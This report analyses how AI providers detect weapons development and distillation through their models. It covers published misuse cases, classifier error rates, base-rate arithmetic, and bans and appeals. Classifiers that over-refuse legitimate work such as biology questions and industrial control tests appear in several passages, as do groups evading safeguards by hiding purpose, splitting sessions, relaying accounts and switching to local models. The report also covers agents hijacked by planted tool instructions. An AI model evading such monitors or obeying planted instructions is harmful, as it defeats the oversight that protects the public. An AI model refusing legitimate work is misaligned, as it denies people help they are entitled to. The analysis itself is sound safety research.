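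Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a larger campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account, or about one every 100 seconds. The greenhouse rover, calling `drive` every ten seconds around the clock, would be ten times as busy. Volume per account is therefore a poor way to distinguish a hostile campaign from a robot, and detection has to rely mostly on coordination between accounts.

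In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend that providers monitor how much an account uses relative to its subscription price, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A factory that starts a new production line could trigger the last two on the first day.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July and manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company gave no hard evidence for the link.

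In November OpenAI returned to the subject in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI now closes thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, removing whole networks at once. A provider can therefore act on patterns at scale, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the closed accounts belonged to people who weren't distilling.

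These systems would find little in a single robot's traffic, because no other accounts are coordinating with it. They would find plenty in a fleet's traffic, but might mistake it for a distillation attack. If 500 delivery robots have separate accounts, follow the same standing instructions and all start at eight o'clock, their traffic is synchronised, repetitive and concentrated on one narrow ability, which is close to how Anthropic describes such an attack.

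Metadata may be more useful for identifying a customer. Anthropic used it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If the same method led to an engineer at a drone manufacturer, the provider would have a reason to examine the account's content, though the engineer might be using Claude for something unrelated to work.

Even the identity can be wrong when requests pass through a relay. In its September report, Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using Moonshot's model to analyse footage of a person from cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic learned about the cameras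 from the content of the requests, not from the account locations, which pointed to other countries. The relay accounts averaged about 56 requests each over the ten days. If a similar relay split a rover's 360 requests an hour evenly among its accounts, no account would receive enough to show the rover's rhythm.

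## What have the laboratories' threat reports found?

Moonshot's relay disguised the origin of the Chengdu requests, but their subject was still visible. Most of the published evidence about weapons work likewise comes from text in which people told a model what they were building.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of them concerned conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to design weapons or write software for them. The other two involved buying goods for Russian defence customers and collecting public information about microwave weapons.

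Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes like these, using recovered hardware and public sources. They often start with wreckage and trace the weapon back to its designers. A provider sees the design work first, perhaps before there is any hardware to recover, and has to work out whether a weapon exists.

These six cases can't show how common such weapons projects are. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, and it warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". It doesn't say how many other weapons projects it stopped. It also has no way to count the ones it missed.

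### A failed rocket test in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen, which Anthropic calls GTG-87001, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

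The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic observed that conversation and inferred the launch from its evidence. It is slightly more cautious about the failure, writing that the test "appears to have failed".

Like a message about a loose cable, a question about a failure is good evidence of a physical machine. But the group also ran flight simulations, and a simulated crash can prompt similar questions. Anthropic, which had the conversations, judged that this was a field test. It doesn't describe what the group sent, which could have been a flight log or a few sentences about what happened, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

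The case also suggests that providers may learn more about weapons that fail than about weapons that work. If the rocket had flown well, the group would have had less reason to come back and discuss it.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and says its view of the wider programme was limited. The group stated the ballistic missile's range of more than 2,000 kilometres as a goal in a coding session, which doesn't show that anyone had built the missile.

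SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI, Anthropic Says* (2026) adds that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area. A connection with the Houthis is therefore plausible, but Anthropic gives only the group's location and doesn't name an organisation behind it.

The group hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

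### Circuit boards in Russia

The Russian engineering case, GTG-27005, includes better evidence of hardware but no evidence that a drone flew. In mid-May 2026, a small team began using Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones that would fly into their targets and explode. During these sessions, the team loaded firmware onto live development boards, which are circuit boards used to test code before it goes into a product, and connected small computers to a simulation.

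Anthropic concluded that the team was doing hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real electronics run the code while a simulator stands in for the rest of the machine. A coding agent's traffic can reveal this kind of work because the agent can run the command that loads firmware onto a board and receive the reply. Someone could fake the reply, but a developer who wants working code has little reason to. The traffic is strong evidence that the team had physical boards, but it isn't evidence that a drone flew. Anthropic describes the swarm as tested in simulation.

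The team's purpose was much easier to establish than the purpose of a `drive` function. It had trained image-recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage, with targets sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". Its demonstrations repeatedly used the same point in Donetsk Oblast, in eastern Ukraine, as the strike location. The design also allowed a small language model on the drone to select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. A war game could also include enemies and a map of Donetsk, but the team loaded drone firmware onto circuit boards, which game developers would be unlikely to do.

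Anthropic is less sure who the team members were. It assesses that they were freelancers, not a state body, and that they mixed civilian and military work and had ties to a regional university. They claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other state-backed programmes, but the company couldn't verify this.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Most of a weapons developer's traffic can be innocent, and finding one of their accounts doesn't necessarily lead to the one used for weapons work.

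The work began in mid-May and the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August, so detection took at most about three and a half months. Anthropic gives no start dates for the other three engineering projects, which could have run for much longer.

### Two Chinese projects without weapons hardware

In the first Chinese case, GTG-17001, a user sought approval for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude helped draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for the system's fire control, which aims and times the weapon's response. The user had Claude play a hostile expert who criticised each draft, then used the criticism to improve the next one. Claude also helped write parts of the fire-control software and a plan for testing it.

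The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector, but the specification was in Chinese and was meant to win over a Chinese defence manufacturer. Anthropic inferred that the user was associated with a Chinese company hoping to supply China's navy, but couldn't identify the company. A long proposal is harder to disguise than a function name because it has to describe the actual product and persuade the intended buyer.

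In the second case, GTG-17002, a user built about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which includes jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. The software analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts, and ranked them by which to suppress first. The user produced 12 versions of it. Partway through, Anthropic observed the user change the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases.

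That change shows which conflict the user had in mind, but not whether the software was for a research paper, a training exercise or a military plan. The same program could serve all three. Anthropic also counted how often the conversations mentioned particular weapons systems, but cautions that the counts reflect the user's interests and not what the software could do.

Anthropic assesses that this user was a defence researcher in China. Account metadata and content flagged by its safeguards both pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. The attribution is more convincing because the two kinds of evidence agree, but Anthropic published neither.

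The user also ran a model on an internal network and connected the targeting software to it. Anthropic learned of the connection but would not receive requests that the software later sent to that model.

### What started the investigations

Anthropic says in nearly the same words each time that it found the activity in all four cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It doesn't say what made it suspicious. The report is more specific about how Anthropic found some other cases. A tip from OpenAI led it to a campaign of political tweets in Kenya, and one of its biology investigations began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application.

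Any of the weapons investigations could have begun with a tip, a blocked request or the customer's location. The Russian team used rented servers to get around Anthropic's rules on where customers may use Claude, and the company banned the torpedo user partly for breaking those rules.

If an unusual connection drew attention to the account and its content only confirmed the suspicion, the method might have missed the same project in a country where Anthropic sells its services openly. None of the six weapons cases involves anyone in the United States or the European Union. That could reflect who misuses Claude for weapons, which accounts investigators examine, or which cases Anthropic chose to publish.

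### Looking for live control

All four cases count as engineering use. In Yemen, Claude worked on the software before the rocket's test and helped investigate the failure afterwards, but Anthropic reports no requests from the rocket during its flight. The Russian drones were meant to carry their own language model. The torpedo proposal was mostly paperwork, and the electronic-warfare software planned attacks in a simulation.

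Two other cases in the report are closer to an operation. A user linked to Iran had Claude help compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces and for identifying and tracking ships using public information. Such a handbook could help someone choose a target, but Anthropic does not report that anyone connected Claude to a weapon or fired one. In the other case, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. This would be live control of a physical device, but the report mentions only the claim.

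Anthropic did find live operations in the hacking cases. A group that it links to Russian espionage used AI to run commands on victims' systems, collect passwords and move through their networks. In hacking, a tool call can be the attack itself, and its result can contain the stolen data. In a physical attack, a command to turn a motor by 30 degrees is only one step, and the provider may never receive the rest.

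The company can therefore investigate misuse while it is happening, at least on computers. None of its weapons cases involves live control, perhaps because few customers use Claude that way, because weapons run their models on board, or because the requests look innocent. The published cases don't show which explanation is right.

A provider can detect that someone is using its model to build a system, yet be unable to see that system in operation. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped the development work but not the surveillance.

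### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 contain even less about physical systems. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, an apparent attempt to recruit US officials and policy analysts, and covert influence operations. The recruitment case's closest connection to the physical world was one account's request for the locations of US federal offices.

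In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese campaigns, one of which spread complaints that data centres were raising household electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group that promoted a supposed community of experts. The community's website was largely copied articles.

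OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. OpenAI's September report was about distillation. None of these cases involves a robot or a weapon.

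Most of the accounts in these reports belonged to people typing into ChatGPT, whereas a robot would normally send its requests through the API. The February report includes one API customer, part of a romance scam in Indonesia. An automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed its targets on to human scammers. OpenAI therefore found a live, automated operation on its API, but it consisted of conversation, so much of the evidence was in the text.

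Influence campaigns are also easier to confirm than weapons projects. After ChatGPT writes a comment, investigators can search the internet for the same words. OpenAI did this in February and found exact matches on social media, which connected its customers to particular accounts. Rocket guidance software is unlikely to be posted publicly, so investigators may have to wait for the customer to mention a launch to learn whether anyone used it.

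This difference could help explain why OpenAI has published so much about propaganda and so little about weapons. The company may also have found weapons projects and kept them private. It acted on the voice-commanded rifle but hasn't explained how it found the developer.

None of Anthropic's six weapons cases or OpenAI's 2026 threat reports describes a provider discovering live control of a robot or weapon from traffic alone. This may not hold for Google and Microsoft, which have their own customers and investigators.

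### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic investigated these cases, decided what they meant and chose what to publish. It has an interest in showing that its investigators are effective. It also campaigns for stronger policies on AI and national security, so it benefits when readers take the threat seriously. The report does include details that don't flatter the company, such as the requests from Yemen that got past its safeguards and the toolkit that its bans couldn't disable. Those details make the account more credible but don't verify it.

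The weapons section includes summaries and diagrams of the conversations, but not their text. SecurityWeek's story relays Anthropic's account of the Yemen case. Anthropic says it shared information about weapons cases with public and private partners, who may have been able to check some of it privately.

One of the surveillance cases, unlike the weapons cases, is supported by a separate investigation that used different evidence. Anthropic found a customer building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked it to a company called S2T. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The capabilities in the brochure closely matched what the customer was doing with Claude.

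Anthropic cites no comparable outside evidence for the four engineering cases. Debris from the Yemen test could provide it, if investigators recovered the rocket's computer and found the same software on it. Without such evidence, the most reliable parts of the account are probably those taken most directly from the conversations, such as the requests for guidance code or the change to the Taiwan scenario. The identities and affiliations depend on more inference.

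It is also hard to judge how much Claude contributed. According to Anthropic, the people in these cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Some could presumably have written the software without Claude, though more slowly.

### Simulated drones and open-weight models

Alongside the threat report, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set of tests that measure what models can contribute. A model writes software for a small simulated drone that has to hit a vehicle. After each launch, the model receives the results and can revise its code before the next one. The model doesn't fly the drone, so these tests also measure engineering use.

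The company tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The table gives the share of launches that hit the vehicle:

| Model | Parked, high-visibility car | Car moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

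Each setting consisted of five trials of 12 launches. Opus 5 hit the parked car in 48 of 60 launches, and Kimi K3 hit it in nine. The launches within a trial aren't independent, because a model that finds a good solution early can keep using it. With only five trials, a small difference between two models could be luck, but the difference between 48 hits and nine is probably real. No model coped consistently with camouflaged vehicles, evasive vehicles, or decoys.

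Kimi K3 came closer to the leading models on an easier task, dropping a simulated payload on a stationary target. Its payload landed within five metres of the target on 83% of flights, compared with 92% for Sonnet 5, and it did better than Sonnet 5 when the target moved slowly. But when the simulation interfered with satellite navigation, the drone running Kimi K3's software typically ended up more than 100 metres from its destination.

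Anthropic considers these results a minimum for what the models can do, because the models worked alone, without internet access, and a human partner could have corrected many of the weaker models' mistakes. But the simulator left out many of the difficulties of real engineering. Its graphics were simpler than real camera images, and its drones had no faulty parts. Opus 5's software, which scored 80% in the simulator, might therefore hit a smaller share of real cars.

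Based on these figures, a weapons developer who switched from Opus 5 to Kimi K3 would get much less help with difficult tasks and somewhat less with easy ones. The provider of Opus 5 would no longer see any of the project's requests, and Kimi K3's maker, Moonshot, would not see them either if the developer ran their own copy. Bans and blocked requests give developers a reason to switch, and the Chinese electronic-warfare researcher already had a model running on an internal network.

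Anthropic similarly warns that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones "should not be mistaken for safety". It has a commercial stake in this comparison, since Moonshot is a competitor, and it uses the findings to argue for protecting democracies' advantage in AI chips. But it also reports a less convenient result, that its own Opus 5 was the best of the tested models at hitting the car.

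### The new weapons classifiers

After finding these cases, Anthropic introduced new classifiers to detect and block traffic about weapons development and high-yield explosives. They add to safeguards that had already stopped many of the Yemen group's requests. The company hasn't described how the classifiers work, and publishing the details would help people evade them.

Anthropic expects that the classifiers "will be imperfect" because the same engineering skills have peaceful and military uses. It argues that they are still better than none, and that it can improve them over time. The drone tests illustrate the overlap between these uses. A film crew might ask Claude for software that keeps a moving car in view and flies a drone towards it. Much of that code could also guide an attack drone, and the clearest difference might be that the film crew's drone stops before it reaches the car.

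Customers are easier to classify when they describe their purpose openly. The Russian team's code had a category for enemies, and the torpedo proposal discussed a naval weapon for more than 200 pages. A classifier could recognise either and still miss a customer who asks only for the film crew's software.

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits both developing and operating weapons, but the public descriptions of the classifiers concern development. Someone developing a weapon may discuss its range, its target or a failed test. A drone already in flight might send only a photograph, with a question about whether it contains a white truck. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the classifiers would catch that request, or how often they would stop the film crew.

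## How often would a detector be wrong?

Those two missing figures have names. The share of weapons requests that a classifier flags is its detection rate. The share of innocent requests that it flags by mistake, such as the film crew's, is its false-positive rate. To know how far to trust an alert, a provider also needs the base rate, which is how common weapons are among everything the classifier examines. From these three numbers it can calculate precision, the share of alerts that are right:

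precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The fraction is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. If weapons are very rare, nearly all the traffic comes from other uses, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

### Twenty weapons among a million projects

Suppose a provider serves 1,000,000 customer projects and 20 of them direct weapons. A detector catches 95% of the weapons projects and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would produce 19 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, a precision of 0.4%. Staff would have to examine about 264 alerts for each weapons project they found. Reviewing all the alerts at half an hour each would take one person more than a year.

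If a second, more careful review keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 17 true alerts and 50 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 25%. But the provider then misses three of the 20 weapons instead of one.

The 25% depends on the two stages making independent errors, but a reviewer who reads the same text as the detector may well make the same mistakes. If the reviewer kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, 1,000 would remain and precision would be under 2%. A review is most useful when it brings in new evidence, such as the customer's website or a conversation with the customer.

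Robots are easier to find than weapons because there are more of them. If 10,000 of the million projects control a robot, a detector with the same error rates would be right about two times in three without any second review:

| | Weapons, first alert | Weapons, after review | Robots, first alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 20 | 20 | 10,000 |
| True alerts | 19 | 17 | 9,500 |
| False alerts | 5,000 | 50 | 4,950 |
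| Precision | 0.4% | 25% | 66% |

A robot detector's false-positive rate might be higher than 0.5%, because a simulator's traffic can closely resemble a robot's. Even so, a provider could be fairly confident that a customer is running a robot but have very little idea whether it is armed.

The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 53,000 for half of the first weapons alerts to be right. No published test of a weapons classifier comes close to showing a rate that low.

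### The nuclear classifier

The best-known figures come from a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The classifier separates conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

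These numbers are easy to mix up. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the remaining 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier labelled harmful, and was later corrected because they were harmful conversations labelled benign.

Only about 27% of the test prompts were benign. The classifier's only errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2).

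FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 81 would be benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to roughly 3.7%. At 3.7%, the classifier would produce 37,000 false alerts in the hypothetical example. To show with similar confidence that the rate was below 1 in 53,000, Anthropic would need to test about 158,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm.

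The 96.2% accuracy is even less useful for predicting performance on real traffic, because accuracy depends on how common each kind of case is. In the example of a million projects, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate even though it would find no weapons.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on this traffic but gives no error rate for it.

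A provider can estimate the false-positive rate on real traffic fairly easily. If weapons cases are very rare, almost everything the detector flags is innocent, so the share of traffic it flags is close to its false-positive rate. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because the provider doesn't know which cases the detector missed, so it has to plant test cases. Anthropic did this by accident when its own testers sent deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them.

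### Published rates for other classifiers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a wider group of classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first generation had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on such queries. In the newer system, a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, so the first stage can make more false alarms without causing refusals. Anthropic also found that the two stages pick up different signals, so their errors may be at least partly independent.

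The 0.05% rate is per query, and a robot can send many queries. At 360 requests an hour, the greenhouse rover would have a request wrongly refused about every five and a half hours. In practice, the refusals would probably be less evenly spread, because one rover's requests are much alike. Most rovers might never have a request refused, while one whose standing instructions contain a phrase that triggers the detector might have nearly all of its requests refused.

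Rates also vary widely with the subject and with how cautious the company is. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its model Claude Fable 5, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A blocked query could go to a less capable model instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the effect on a test of graduate-level science questions run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. The difference implies that the safeguards blocked at least 37% of the questions in an ordinary science exam.

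Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that fallbacks on biology queries fell by about 85% in testing. By the company's revised standard, most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary. Anthropic had expected this and accepted it to release the model sooner.

Catching more misuse usually means tolerating more mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures include both refusals by the model itself and blocks by the software around it.

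*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. When set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult innocent sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read only the text. Providers could use this method because they run the model, but an outsider reading the messages could not.

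A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of a million projects would produce 50,000 false alerts. Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify than the sessions Alfano and colleagues chose, but their test left out some of the hardest passages. A language model labelled the data by working through a set of policy questions, and it left a passage unlabelled when different answers led to different verdicts. A request for software that follows a car might be one of those passages.

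### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how poorly a detector that seems good can perform when its target is rare. Their detectors searched records of AI agents' tool calls for signs that an agent was following instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. A provider would also search tool-call records for signs of a robot. In the 11 earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases.

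When Abbasi and colleagues assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one (a precision of 7.6%). That detector had scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it ranks attacks above innocent sessions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Weapons in the hypothetical example are a thousand times rarer than those attacks.

Precision also depended on how many of the innocent sessions resembled attacks. With the same detector and the same 2% attack rate, it ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A weapons detector could therefore be much less precise for a provider with many drone companies among its customers than for a provider that mostly serves law firms.

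The ranking of the detectors also reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools that appeared in the training data, so the detector that looked best beforehand could be the wrong choice. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this. None of the detectors trained on one collection of sessions did better than chance on a second collection. Robot developers write and name their own functions, so a weapons detector would constantly encounter unfamiliar tools.

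Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to refuse. If someone asks for help arming a rover and the model declines, an alert correctly identifies a harmful request, but the model hasn't helped to build anything. Two companies with identical detectors could publish different false-alarm rates if they count this case differently. The paper warns against treating its scores as evidence that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

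No provider appears to have published a false-positive rate for detecting robots or conventional weapons. The figures for biology, nuclear weapons and hacking show roughly what such classifiers can achieve, but those subjects have a more distinctive vocabulary than robot control, where a function may just be called `drive`.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Companies' transparency pages offer another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic had published the same totals for the preceding six months. The percentages below follow from them:

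| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The percentages are approximate, because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

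The 0.37% almost certainly understates how many bans were mistakes. About 96% of bans drew no appeal. Some customers with a good case will have opened another account, moved to a competitor or given up, since Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account and fill in a form to appeal. Reviewers can also wrongly reject an appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the bans in the first half of 2026 would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. But it is so far above the 42,000 reversals that they are a poor measure of how many bans were mistakes.

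Even an exact count of wrongful bans would not give a false-positive rate without the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic checked. The totals also combine bans for different offences: repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, and sign-ups from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. A wave of fraudulent accounts like those in the distillation campaigns could add many correct bans and lower the share of mistaken ones, even if the company got no better at judging drone projects.

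OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for data and reports about child safety, but no totals for bans or appeals. The company also reports on its content moderation under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services covered by that data as ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search feature, custom GPTs, the Sora video generator and the developer forum, but does not list the API.

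### Innocent projects that look like weapons

A weapons detector would probably make most of its mistakes on a small group of projects that share a weapon's vocabulary, its mathematics or both:

| Project | What looks like a weapon | What might clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby drone that films a cyclist | It locks on to a moving target and follows it | It keeps its distance |
| Crop-spraying drone | It releases a load at set coordinates and corrects for wind | Field maps and tank levels |
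| Flight simulator | Missiles, crashes and realistic sensor readings | A command that resets the world |
| Shooting game | Enemies, ammunition and a `fire` function | Scores and extra lives |
| Defence student's coursework | Equations for guiding a missile | Exercise numbers and no hardware |
| Safety test | A deliberate attempt to build or direct a weapon | Confirmation from the tester |

The evidence in the last column is rarely conclusive. A weapons team may use a simulator before it builds anything, as the Russian drone developers did, and a student may later take a job at a missile company.

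Safety tests are the hardest to tell apart from real projects, because testers try to make them realistic. In Anthropic's simulated strike tests, the feedback after each launch included the flight path, sensor logs and pictures from the drone's camera. The drone ran Betaflight, firmware that is also popular with hobbyists. Anyone reading that traffic without knowing who sent it or why could reasonably conclude that a customer was developing an attack drone, because the content is the same as in a real project.

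Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 block tests of industrial control systems, although many such tests are legitimate. Anthropic says legitimacy depends on context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Until it has better ways to check, the company blocks all such tests. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave what it calls a safety margin. An engineer blocked from testing the controls of their own factory would consider that a mistake, but under Anthropic's rules the classifier would have worked as intended.

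Some false alarms are unrelated to a project's purpose. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that hexadecimal sequences and other encoded data can trigger the filters because they resemble attempts to hide a message. Long system prompts with complicated conditions can also trigger them. Machines often report faults in hexadecimal, and a careful developer may write a long list of conditions for when a robot must stop. Both would make false alarms more likely.

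### When a working machine loses its model

Wrongly blocking a command to a machine can do more harm than wrongly blocking an essay, because the machine may be in the middle of a task. If the greenhouse rover stops, the gardener can fetch it, but a delivery drone might hover until its battery runs low. The agent that supervised DNA copying at the University of Washington had to stop the procedure at the right moment, and a refusal just before then could have ruined the sample.

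The safe stop that Anthropic requires when a connection fails may not help here, because a refusal doesn't look like a failed connection. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a blocked API request returns code 200, which normally means success, along with a stop reason. If the customer's software only checks that the connection is working, it may not detect that the model has stopped sending commands.

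API customers who want a weaker model to take over have to set this up themselves. The replacement might judge distances differently or misread a picture that the first model understood, so a developer would need to test the robot with both. The safety checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a photograph or a sensor log could trigger a block even when the customer has typed nothing unusual.

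OpenAI has a separate monitor that looks for models acting outside their instructions. It can pause or end a conversation automatically, and an API conversation that it has stopped cannot resume. If this happened while a robot arm was holding a glass beaker, the customer's software would have to start a new conversation and tell the model what the arm was holding.

### Choosing a response

A provider doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alert and closing an account. OpenAI's system card describes a range of responses to suspected biological and cyber misuse: extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for vetted access, limits on certain capabilities, and suspension or a ban. For a suspected weapon, the options might compare like this:

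| Response | What an innocent customer loses | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Some privacy | Low |
| Ask | Time spent explaining the project | Low to moderate |
| Restrict | Some functions, or the stronger model | Moderate, or high if a machine is running |
| Ban | The whole product, for all its users | High |
| Report | Possibly a police investigation | High, unless someone is in immediate danger |

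How much confidence a response requires depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If failing to act on a real weapon is 99 times as harmful as acting on an innocent project, a response is worthwhile once the chance of a weapon exceeds 1%. If it is only three times as harmful, the chance has to exceed 25%. This assumes that the response would stop the weapon. A ban does less good if the developer switches to an open-weight model, so it needs stronger evidence to justify the harm to innocent customers.

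Watching flagged projects makes sense even when only 0.4% of the first alerts are correct, provided the company has enough staff or software. Automated monitoring would not disturb the customer's machine, and it could show whether a suspicious request was isolated. But the company would also be scrutinizing about 5,000 innocent projects more closely.

Asking the customer is often the quickest way to clear an innocent one. A company that makes crop sprayers can name its product and send a brochure. But a weapons developer can lie, and will know from the question that the provider is suspicious. Anthropic (2026) describes a Russian procurement manager who had Claude draft emails asking for quotes on behalf of an unnamed research organisation, when the goods were probably for government and defence customers. Someone with a cover story for suppliers could give the same story to a provider.

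Restrictions can be fairly precise if the provider knows which user caused the alert. OpenAI lets API customers attach a safety identifier for each end user to their traffic. If a robot maker did this for its 500 customers, OpenAI could block one suspicious customer without cutting off the other 499. Without identifiers, it might have to restrict all 500 or do nothing.

Bans are hard to defend at 25% precision, because they would shut down three innocent projects for every weapon. A provider would do better to investigate the 67 remaining alerts individually, since that is a manageable number. It could suspend an account sooner if the evidence suggested that an armed machine was already operating, but it would have to consider what the machine might do when the commands stopped.

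Reporting an innocent customer to the authorities can harm them more than a ban would, and an apology may not undo the harm. But if the traffic suggests that someone is about to get hurt, waiting for certainty could be worse than making a mistaken report. The provider can report what it knows and say what it is unsure about.

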